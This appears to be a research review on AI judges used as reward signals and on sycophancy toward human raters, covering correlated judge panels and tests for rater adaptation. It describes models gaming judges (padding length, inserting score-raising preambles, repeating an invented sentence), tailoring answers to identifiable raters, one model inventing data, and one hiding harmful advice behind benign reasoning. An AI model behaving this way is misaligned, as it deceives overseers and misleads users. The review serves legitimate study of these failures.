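AI judges sometimes reward text that adds no meaning. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which trivial surface text made strong judges accept wrong answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated prompt-improver that found the terms its judge rated highly and put them in a standard preamble to every explanation. The preamble raised the score without adding meaning. In one of Yue and Vance's runs, which omitted the usual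 penalty for drifting from the starting model, the trained model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, and its judge accepted it.

Answer length is a more ordinary example. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model against different judges. Training against one judge raised the share of answers that reached a 4,000-character limit from 4% to 97%. With another judge, a length penalty kept answers short without lowering their quality score.

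Three experiments compared the training judge's verdicts with a measure not used in training. In the first two, the models solved school maths problems, so the researchers could check the answers. The third, from *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), used a stronger AI judge as the independent measure, which is less certain than an answer key.

| Experiment | Training judge | Independent measure |
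|---|---|---|
| Zhou: a model judges its own maths answers | Accepted 72% of answers before training, 94% after | Accuracy went from 21% to 20% |
| Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*: a larger model judges a small one | Accepted 69% before, 90% after | Accuracy went from 61% to 59% |
| Yang and colleagues: a judge scores medical answers | Score rose to 72% | Stronger judge's score peaked at 31%, then fell to about 28% |

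Wang also trained the small model with the same method but rewarded it for correct answers, and its accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points. Since the method can improve this model, the judge's errors probably explain why the model didn't improve when the judge set the rewards.

A judge can overrate a model most on tasks that the model usually fails, because the judge's pass rate can exceed the model's accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. Zhou kept accuracy low by having the model answer without reasoning first, and after training the gap between pass rate and accuracy was 74 points. When a similar model reasoned step by step and got 84% of the answers right, the gap after training was about 9 points.

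Judges of similar size can also differ widely in how much a model can sway them, so choosing one by size alone is risky. Wang trained a very small model against three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each from a different family. The rate at which the most resistant judge accepted wrong answers rose by 37% of the gap between its starting value and 100%. For the least resistant judge, it rose by 85% of the gap.

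### Which of a judge's errors spread

A judge's mistakes do harm beyond the training data only if the model applies what it learned from them to new prompts. Yue and Vance studied this in 814 training runs. Their models answered short factual questions and earned 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know".

A judge's errors about single answers hardly carried over to new questions. On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points, because the model had memorised particular wrong answers to the training questions.

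A judge's errors about a whole kind of question did spread to the model. One judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training, the model said "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about other former states that it had answered correctly before. The judge rejected the training answers because of a strict threshold, not ignorance. To teach the model caution, the researchers had set the judge to accept only answers it considered more than 98% likely to be right, and it gave "Rome" 96%.

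To check that these 12 verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance changed them by hand and left the rest of the training data alone. With a less strict grader, the refusal rate was 5% when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. The loss did not show up in overall accuracy or the overall share of refusals. Preferences about the form of an answer also spread. When a grader rewarded long wrong answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions.

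In the antibiotics case, a judge that wrongly rejects one correction about colds should do little damage, but one that marks down any reply telling people to stop a treatment could change the model's advice about many illnesses. This is a guess, because the experiments covered only short answers from fairly small models.

### How many independent votes a panel has

Adding more judges, the obvious remedy, may not improve on the best single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that a panel of nine models did no better than its best member, apart from a negligible 0.2 points on one of four datasets. Kohli also describes a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller, varied models evaluated answers better than a single large judge, but points out that their comparison was with the average judge.

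The reason is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli reports that Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on some tests, models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{independent}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

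Unlike the effective number of raters, this figure takes account of shared errors. However many judges the developer adds, it can't exceed 1/ρ.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
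| Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Using judges from different companies doesn't prevent them from sharing errors. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same one. They cite a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

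Mixing strong and weak judges gave the most independent votes, but not always the most accurate verdicts. On one test, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. A panel of weak judges can be wrong more often than one good judge, even if the weak judges' errors are unrelated.

### Training against several judges

These figures describe judges that evaluate a fixed set of answers. In training, the model can also search for answers that all the judges get wrong. Yue and Vance conclude from two earlier studies, by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't remove it, partly because the models share errors.

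AI judges have the same weakness. When Yue and Vance trained models on the majority verdict of five strict judges, the models still refused to answer 85% and 95% of the questions about capitals of former states whose answers they had known. Zhou used a stricter rule, counting an answer as correct only if judges from three model families all accepted it. Training raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%, while accuracy stayed the same. A larger judge not used in training accepted 56% of the wrong answers before training and 85% after. Its rate rose less after training against one judge, from 57% to 77%, though on a larger set of questions. A model that has to satisfy several judges at once may learn errors that convince judges in general.

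Liu and colleagues had more success by using disagreement between judges. They trained a model on medical questions with two judges and tested it on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. With the judges' scores averaged, the model scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training with each judge alone. Ignoring the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347, slightly above the 0.339 from the best of five single judges.

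Another version, which also gave more weight to confident judges, reached 0.364. But one of that version's two training judges also scored the HealthBench answers, so the result may be inflated. On science questions with known answers, the best pair of judges beat the best single judge by only 0.6 percentage points. Ignoring cases where the judges disagree can remove errors that only one judge makes, but it can't remove errors that both make, because the judges agree in those cases.

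In Zhou's experiments, changing how the judge worked helped more than adding judges. A judge told to check each answer by recomputing it still accepted 72% of the wrong ones. When the same judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. It could solve 93% of the problems itself, but seeing a plausible answer first had swayed it. Answering first works only if the judge can do the task and the answers are easy to compare. It made the results worse for the smallest judge, whose own answers were mostly wrong.

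### Changing judges or criteria during training

No published experiment appears to have rotated AI judges between training steps. In principle, picking one of several judges at random for each step should give roughly the same average reward as using the mean of all their scores, so it would keep the errors they share. It could still make one judge's quirks harder to exploit, because a response that only that judge scored highly would earn a high reward only when that judge was picked.

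Yang and colleagues tested a related idea by keeping the same judge and varying the criteria it used to score each response. For the antibiotics question, the criteria might include correcting the mistake, naming warning signs and using clear language. At each training step, the researchers left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them.

Late in training, a stronger judge gave the largest model an average of 57.4% on science questions when training left out half the criteria, compared with 50.4% under ordinary training. On medical questions, the averages were 30.1% and 28.2%. Leaving out criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points under ordinary training. Because the judge used in training never changed, any bias in how it read all the criteria would have remained.

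### Seven models that graded one another

A model can also respond to a particular judge without training by revising its work after feedback. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had a "writer" model produce a data analysis with code and a short paper. A "grader" model scored the project on 26 criteria and commented on it, and the writer then revised it. This happened twice. Seven models each took both roles, which gave 49 pairs, and each pair ran three times.

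The average score from each run's own grader rose 17 points, from 59% to 76%. Alexander also had all seven models mark the first and final versions. The average score from the six models other than the writer rose 15 points, from 58% to 73%.

Those six usually included the run's own grader. If the gain was again 17 points with that grader, it was about 14.7 with the others, so most of the gain carried over to outside graders. Because the published averages are rounded, the part specific to the run's own grader could be anywhere from zero to about five points.

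Much of the gain came from having more time to work.

| What the writer had | Average score from the six other models |
|---|---|
| First submission | 58% |
| One long session with the whole budget of time and tool use | 63% |
| Two revisions without feedback | 65% |
| Two revisions with feedback | 73% |

Revising with feedback raised scores by 8 points more than revising without it, and nearly two thirds of that difference came from one writer, Claude Haiku 4.5. It had often invented its data, which earned an automatic zero, and the graders' feedback pointed out the invention. Inventing data is a real fault, and any competent grader should reward a writer for correcting it.

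Two other differences between graders don't show that a writer changed its work to suit its grader, although they are easy to mistake for such adaptation. Marking the same submissions, the strictest grader gave an average of 55% and the most lenient gave 78%, but a lenient grader is lenient from the first round. Models also scored their own final work about 9 points higher than other models scored it, but the models that scored themselves highly also tended to score everyone highly.

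Agreement among the graders doesn't show that the work was correct either. Alexander planted faults in a project that scored 95% on average. It still scored 92% with either a false headline result or software tests that checked nothing. Only invented data lowered the score much, and even then one of the seven graders gave full marks. The outside graders could therefore confirm an improvement while missing the same errors as the original grader.

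### What carries over to human pools

The results apply most directly to the reward model in ordinary RLHF, which is also a single fixed judge, no matter how many people supplied the ratings.

The finding about kinds of question probably carries over too. In Yue and Vance's experiment, 12 verdicts among 750 training questions determined how the model treated a whole category. If one pharmacist rates all the questions about a rare drug, a consistent mistake could spread similarly, while occasional slips should matter much less. A developer should therefore look for rejected answers that cluster by subject, even when the pool is large.

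These numbers don't carry over to human raters. People seem to share fewer errors than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human answers are worth about 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The estimate treats people as interchangeable and, like the earlier comparison of 32 AI judges with people, can't count errors that most people make. Human raters also change over time, unlike the judges in these experiments.

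Developers could still use Zhou's most successful method, which is to have the judge write its own answer before reading the model's replies. A pharmacist who first writes a short answer to the antibiotics question may be harder to sway with a plausible mistake. Zhou tested this only on AI judges, but a developer could test it on people by asking a random half of the raters to write their own answers first and giving all the raters some replies with known errors.

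## Testing whether a model has adapted to its raters

Higher ratings after training may mean that a model's answers improved or that it learned what its raters like. Asking the same raters again can't settle this, because they would approve in either case. A developer can learn more by bringing in new raters, checking answers against the facts and changing the information the model receives about its rater. The developer has to start preparing for these tests before training.

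### Reserving raters

The developer should recruit and screen more raters than the training needs, then pick some at random and keep their judgements out of the training data. Raters hired later, or by another route, may differ from those used in training for reasons unrelated to the model. OpenAI's test of InstructGPT had this weakness. OpenAI hired new raters from the same suppliers but did not give them the screening test that the original pool of about 40 had passed (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The new raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and the original raters 72.6%, so the two groups may have judged differently from the start.

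Reserved raters also stop being new once their verdicts affect the model. If a developer shows them five versions and releases the one they like best, that version will tend to suit them, so the next test needs different raters.

Raters held in reserve at random share the training pool's supplier, instructions and screening, so testing on them can show whether the model learned individual raters' tastes, but not whether it exploits errors built in by the hiring process. A second reserve group, from a different supplier or profession, helps detect those errors. Raters who have never seen the model's output may still share the training raters' bias if they work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that workers may move between labelling harmful content and comparing responses for the same supplier, and carry the strain of one job into the other.

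Every judgement also needs a code that identifies its rater throughout the project. Pandita and colleagues found few public datasets that keep such codes.

### Showing both groups the same outputs

After training, familiar and new raters judge the same pairs of replies, one from the trained model and one from the starting model, without knowing which is which. If familiar raters favour the trained model more strongly than new raters do, it has probably learned some of their tastes. Both groups should work in the same weeks, because standards drift. The prompts should include whatever the model normally receives about the familiar raters, such as their profiles or their own messages. Otherwise, a model that caters only to people it recognises would behave normally during the test.

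In OpenAI's test, new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from, at about the same rate as the raters who had supplied its training data. Ouyang and colleagues also split the training raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating so that each group was held out once. The reward models predicted the choices of held-out raters with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training groups.

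The 2.8-point gap suggests that the reward models learned a little about particular people and much more about tastes that the whole pool shared. The familiar raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so neither figure leaves much room for improvement. If the 72.4% includes comparisons that the reward models had trained on, part of the gap comes from memorizing those comparisons rather than learning the raters' tastes.

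Any developer with rater codes can repeat the five-group test without buying new ratings. But the test covers only the reward model, and a policy trained hard against that reward model could magnify a small gap. The test also can't detect an error common to all five groups, and OpenAI's version did not measure sycophancy.

### Lessons from people who wrote test questions

A model can depend much more heavily on particular people when their own writing is part of the data. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three collections of test items that crowd workers wrote for language models. The workers did not rate outputs, and the study did not measure sycophancy, but it is relevant to author-coupled rating, where raters' messages also become part of the training data.

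| Collection | Writers | Accuracy without and with the writer's code | How well a model recognised the busiest writers (1 is perfect) | Change on items by unseen occasional writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, science questions | 84 | 52.2% and 56.4% | 0.8 for the busiest | −12 to −23 points |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 132 | 53.6% and 55.3% | 0.76 to 0.91 | −10 to +7 points |
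| MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 380 | 82.9% and 84.5% | Below 0.5 | −5 to +3 points |

The busiest OpenBookQA writer wrote 24% of the items. For the last column, Geva and colleagues compared groups of five occasional writers with random test sets of the same size. Scores were lower for all five OpenBookQA groups, but in the other two collections some groups scored higher and others lower. The CommonsenseQA results also varied a lot between runs, while the MNLI results hardly varied.

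Unseen writers might have written harder items. The researchers checked this for the busiest writers by moving 10% to 30% of one writer's items from the test set into training. If the items were just harder, this should have made little difference. But accuracy on the writer's remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had been unfamiliar with the writer. In MNLI, the largest collection, accuracy barely changed.

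A developer could use the same check on raters. If new raters approve of the model's answers less than the original raters do, the developer can add a few of the new raters' judgements to the training data and retrain. A quick rise in their approval on other prompts would suggest that the model hadn't learned their tastes, though it wouldn't show that catering to those tastes makes the answers better.

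### How many raters the comparison needs

Suppose familiar raters prefer the trained model's reply 72% of the time and new raters 69% of the time, a gap about as large as the one in OpenAI's five-group test. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs this many independent comparisons from each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.72 \times 0.28 + 0.69 \times 0.31)}{(0.72 - 0.69)^2} \approx 3{,}600$$

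Comparisons by the same person aren't independent, because someone who likes the trained model's style will keep voting for it. Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, give the standard correction. If each rater makes *m* comparisons, and the correlation between two comparisons by the same rater is ρ, the number needed grows by a factor of

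$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With 100 comparisons per rater and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 2.98. Each group then needs about 10,800 ratings from 108 raters.

A developer can't make up for having fewer raters by asking each one to make more comparisons. Twenty raters who make 100 comparisons each provide as much information as 671 independent comparisons. If they make 1,000 each, the figure rises only to 953, and it can never exceed 20/0.02, or 1,000. A developer with 20 raters per group could therefore detect a gap of about six points at best. Detecting the three-point gap takes at least 73 raters per group, however many comparisons each makes.

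When some raters make many more comparisons than others, this limit depends on the effective number of raters instead of the headcount. WebGPT had 56 contractors but an effective number of at most 18, so at this correlation their comparisons could never have been equivalent to more than 900 independent ones.

The correlation of 0.02 may be too low. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories by different models. The share of each student's votes that went to models trained to reason ranged from 36.7% to 80%. The estimates for overall preference imply a correlation between 0.05 and 0.15. However, seven people are too few to estimate it precisely, and taste in fiction probably varies more than taste in medical advice.

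| Correlation within a rater | Ratings per group, at 100 per rater | Raters per group | Fewest raters that could ever be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10,800 | 108 | 73 |
| 0.05 | 21,600 | 216 | 182 |
| 0.10 | 39,500 | 395 | 363 |

A developer who plans for a correlation of 0.02 and hires 108 raters per group would have only about a 31% chance of detecting the gap if the true correlation were 0.10. Such mistakes reduce the chance of detection most when groups are small. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* gives an example in which the planned correlation is 0.005 but the true one is 0.01. The chance of detecting an effect falls from 80% to 70.8% with five clusters per group, but only to 77.7% with 20.

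The developer can estimate the correlation from ratings it already has. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes a more flexible method, which is to fit a statistical model to earlier ratings and then simulate studies with different numbers of raters and items.

Ignoring who made each rating also produces false positives. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) simulated comparisons between equally good systems, with 100 documents and three judgements per summary. When the same three people did all the judging, standard tests found a difference about 40% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. The study recommends using statistical models that account for each rater's own preferences, or averaging the ratings into independent blocks before testing. It also found that giving each rater different documents was more informative than having several raters judge the same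 ones. For the comparison here, that means having one familiar and one new rater judge each pair of replies, and using as many different pairs as the budget allows.

AI judges may have different preferences from the hundreds of new people they would replace. In the story study, researchers had tuned a set of AI judges to match human ratings of earlier stories. Those judges preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while the students gave it 55.2% of their votes.

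### Checking approval against the facts

New raters may share the familiar raters' mistakes, so the developer also needs a standard from outside both groups.

For factual questions, the developer can prepare prompts that contain a false belief and settle the correct answers before testing any model. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) did this with questions from an existing sycophancy test. The researchers selected the questions by a fixed, random-looking rule so that no result could influence the choice, then checked each one against primary sources. They could not confirm the answers to 15 of the 144 questions and dropped them without replacement. A developer who trusted the original answers might have blamed a model or its raters for some of these doubtful cases.

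When advice has no answer key, specialists can review a random sample of it with access to sources and no time limit. They should judge correctness separately from tone and length, so that their own tastes don't become the standard.

InstructGPT's results show why approval and accuracy both need measuring. Most versions answered truthfully more often than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, so they probably deserved part of their higher approval. But the smallest version was slightly less truthful than the GPT-3 model of the same size, and new and familiar raters both still greatly preferred it. New raters' approval can therefore rise while a model's truthfulness falls. This doesn't prove that any answer misled the raters, because they judged answers to customers' prompts and not to the test questions.

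### Changing the identity cues

The next test needs no new raters. The developer asks the model the same question with a familiar rater's profile, with another person's profile and with no profile, and counts how often the model endorses a false belief in each case. If the answer changes with the profile when the facts do not depend on it, the model is tailoring its answer to the reader.

The swap must leave the task unchanged, so every version of a question about antibiotics must keep any mention of a penicillin allergy, while the rater's politics, age or liking for flattery can change. If raters write their own prompts, someone else can reword them to disguise each rater's writing style.

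Each question serves as its own control, so this test needs a much smaller sample than comparing groups of people. Suppose switching to the familiar profile changes the model's response from correction to agreement on 6% of questions and from agreement to correction on 2%. With about 390 different questions, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting that imbalance.

A difference doesn't prove that training on ratings caused it, since finished models often respond to profiles of people who never rated them. The developer should therefore run the same swap on the starting model. If the trained model's answers change more with the profile than the starting model's do, training probably contributed.

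The questions and profiles should resemble those used in training, because standard tests can miss behaviour that depends on particular cues. Williams and colleagues point out that this puts outsiders at a disadvantage, since only the company that trained the model has those prompts. An outside auditor would need those prompts, or at least a tool that runs the swap on them.

Reading the model's written reasoning is a less reliable check. Williams and colleagues examined the reasoning of a model that had learned to give harmful advice to vulnerable users. The reasoning nearly always described the advice as good for the user and rarely included a harmful motive. A developer who searched it for plans to win approval would have missed most cases.

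### Looking at each rater

An average over all raters can hide a model that targets a few of them. Suppose the model gives two of the 108 familiar raters exactly what they want, and their approval rises from 69% to 100%. The group's average then rises by less than 0.6 percentage points, which the comparison above has almost no chance of detecting.

The two raters do stand out individually. At a correlation of 0.02, honest differences in taste and luck would give the raters' approval rates a standard deviation of about eight percentage points, so 100% is nearly four standard deviations above the average. A rise to 80% would not stand out, because several raters would probably approve that often anyway. If a rater's approval rate is high, the developer has reason to look closer and can ask new raters to judge the replies that rater approved, and check those replies for errors.

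Leaving out one rater at a time shows how much a result depends on each person. *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) did this with ratings from three people, who judged how well emojis from eight models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Removing a rater changed the winning model in two of the three cases, and one model's rank ranged from first to last. The study would have needed 27 raters to reach a conventional standard of reliability, and with only three, no number of sentences would have been enough.

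Separating the results by rater can also show what each one rewards. On a five-point scale, one of the three raters gave 0.33 points more for each additional emoji, another gave 0.09 more, and the third showed no clear preference. The average of 0.16 described none of them well. A model that could recognise the first rater would gain from adding emojis for that person, so the developer could look for this behaviour in the identity test.

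### Reading the results together

| Familiar raters' approval | New raters' approval | Checked accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises as much | Rises | The answers improved, though flattery may still add to the approval |
| Rises | Rises less | Rises or stays level | The model fits its original raters, or the two groups differed from the start |
| Rises | Rises as much | Stays level or falls | The model exploits a bias that both groups share |
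| Rises | Rises as much | Falls only with certain profiles | The model targets some raters, and new raters share their weakness |
| Falls | Falls | Rises | Raters dislike accurate answers, such as corrections |

The second pattern is the only one in which new raters' judgments are enough to alert the developer, though the cause may still be unclear. If both groups also judged some pairs before training, the developer can check whether the gap already existed. If the group from another supplier approves less than the random reserve does, the likely cause is a taste that the original supplier's workers share.

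Finding no gap is weak evidence when the groups are small. A test with 20 raters per group would often miss even a true gap of five points. The developer should report the range of gaps consistent with the data, such as "between −3 and +7 points", not just that the difference was statistically insignificant. A team with only twelve pharmacists can't run a useful comparison between familiar and new raters, and should spend its budget on checking facts and swapping identity cues.

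### The missing experiment

These tests can show that a model has adapted to its raters, but not whether a different pool would have prevented it. Finding that out requires training several models, each on the same number of ratings from a different pool. No published experiment appears to have varied pool size, identifiability and rotation in this way and measured sycophancy.

The closest work on size is by Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. They derived a limit on how far a reward model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the wider population. With *m* raters who give *n* ratings each, and when *m* is large, the limit is roughly proportional to

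$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}\right)}$$

where the two variances describe how much the error varies between raters and within one rater's judgements. More ratings per person reduce only the second, so with a fixed number of raters some uncertainty always remains. For a fixed budget, the limit is lowest when every rating comes from a different person.

Barreto and colleagues also had varying numbers of simulated raters rank the same training data, then tested their reward model on 500 simulated users who had rated none of it. The model learns a set of general tastes and weights them for each person. It predicted new users' preferences better when it had trained on more raters, and it needed only about 30 comparisons to adapt to each user. They measured prediction and not sycophancy, but the result suggests a possible drawback of large pools. A system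 trained on many people may get better at working out what a stranger wants to hear, and new raters would then approve of its answers as much as familiar raters do.

An experiment on sycophancy could use five rounds of training with 4,000 comparisons in each. Replacing raters also increases the total number of people involved, so the experiment would need three kinds of rater pool to separate the two effects.

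| Pool | Raters in each round | Raters in total | Comparisons per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and fixed | 10 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Small and rotating | 10 | 50 | 400 |
| Larger and fixed | 50 | 50 | 400 |

Comparing the two fixed pools shows the effect of size. The rotating pool has as many raters at a time as the smaller fixed pool and as many in total as the larger one. If the rotating pool produces less sycophancy than the smaller fixed pool but about as much as the larger one, the benefit probably comes from having more raters in total rather than from rotating them.

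To test the effect of identifiability, researchers would train two versions of the model with each kind of pool. In one version, the model and the reward model receive a profile of the person who will rate the reply. In the other, they receive a random person's profile of the same length, because extra text alone can make some models more agreeable. The profiles should include answers to a quiz on common misconceptions, to show which raters believe, for example, that antibiotics cure colds. People other than the raters should write the prompts, so that the prompts don't reveal who the raters are.

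All six conditions should start from the same model and draw raters at random from the same group of recruits. Ten people can easily include a few with unusual tastes, so each condition needs several separate pools. Five pools per condition would mean 30 training runs, 1,100 raters and 600,000 comparisons. At two minutes per comparison and £9 an hour, the rate the PRISM project paid, wages would come to about £180,000.

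Following Shapira and colleagues' definition, the main outcome could be how often the model endorses a false belief, averaged over prompts that signal such a belief. Researchers should measure it with profiles of familiar raters, profiles of new raters and no profile. If the model used proverbs to please a rater who likes them, this measure wouldn't change, so researchers should also compare approval by familiar and new raters.

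If shared bias is the main cause, all six conditions should become about equally sycophantic. If the model mostly exploits individuals, accurate profiles should make the most difference in the small fixed pool, where it can learn from 2,000 judgements by each person. If accurate profiles instead raise sycophancy equally in every pool, even towards strangers, that would suggest that the model has learned to tailor its answers to people in general, and that withholding information about raters matters more than recruiting more of them.

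Researchers could test part of the question about size more cheaply with existing data. In Meta's Community Alignment collection, the median rater made 67 comparisons. If the data include rater codes, researchers could train one reward model on 6,700 comparisons by 100 people (67 each) and another on 6,700 by 3,350 people (two each). They would then count how often each reward model scores agreement with a false belief above a correction. The result would apply to author-coupled rating, because the raters in that collection themselves conversed with the models. It would not cover rotation or pools as small as ten.
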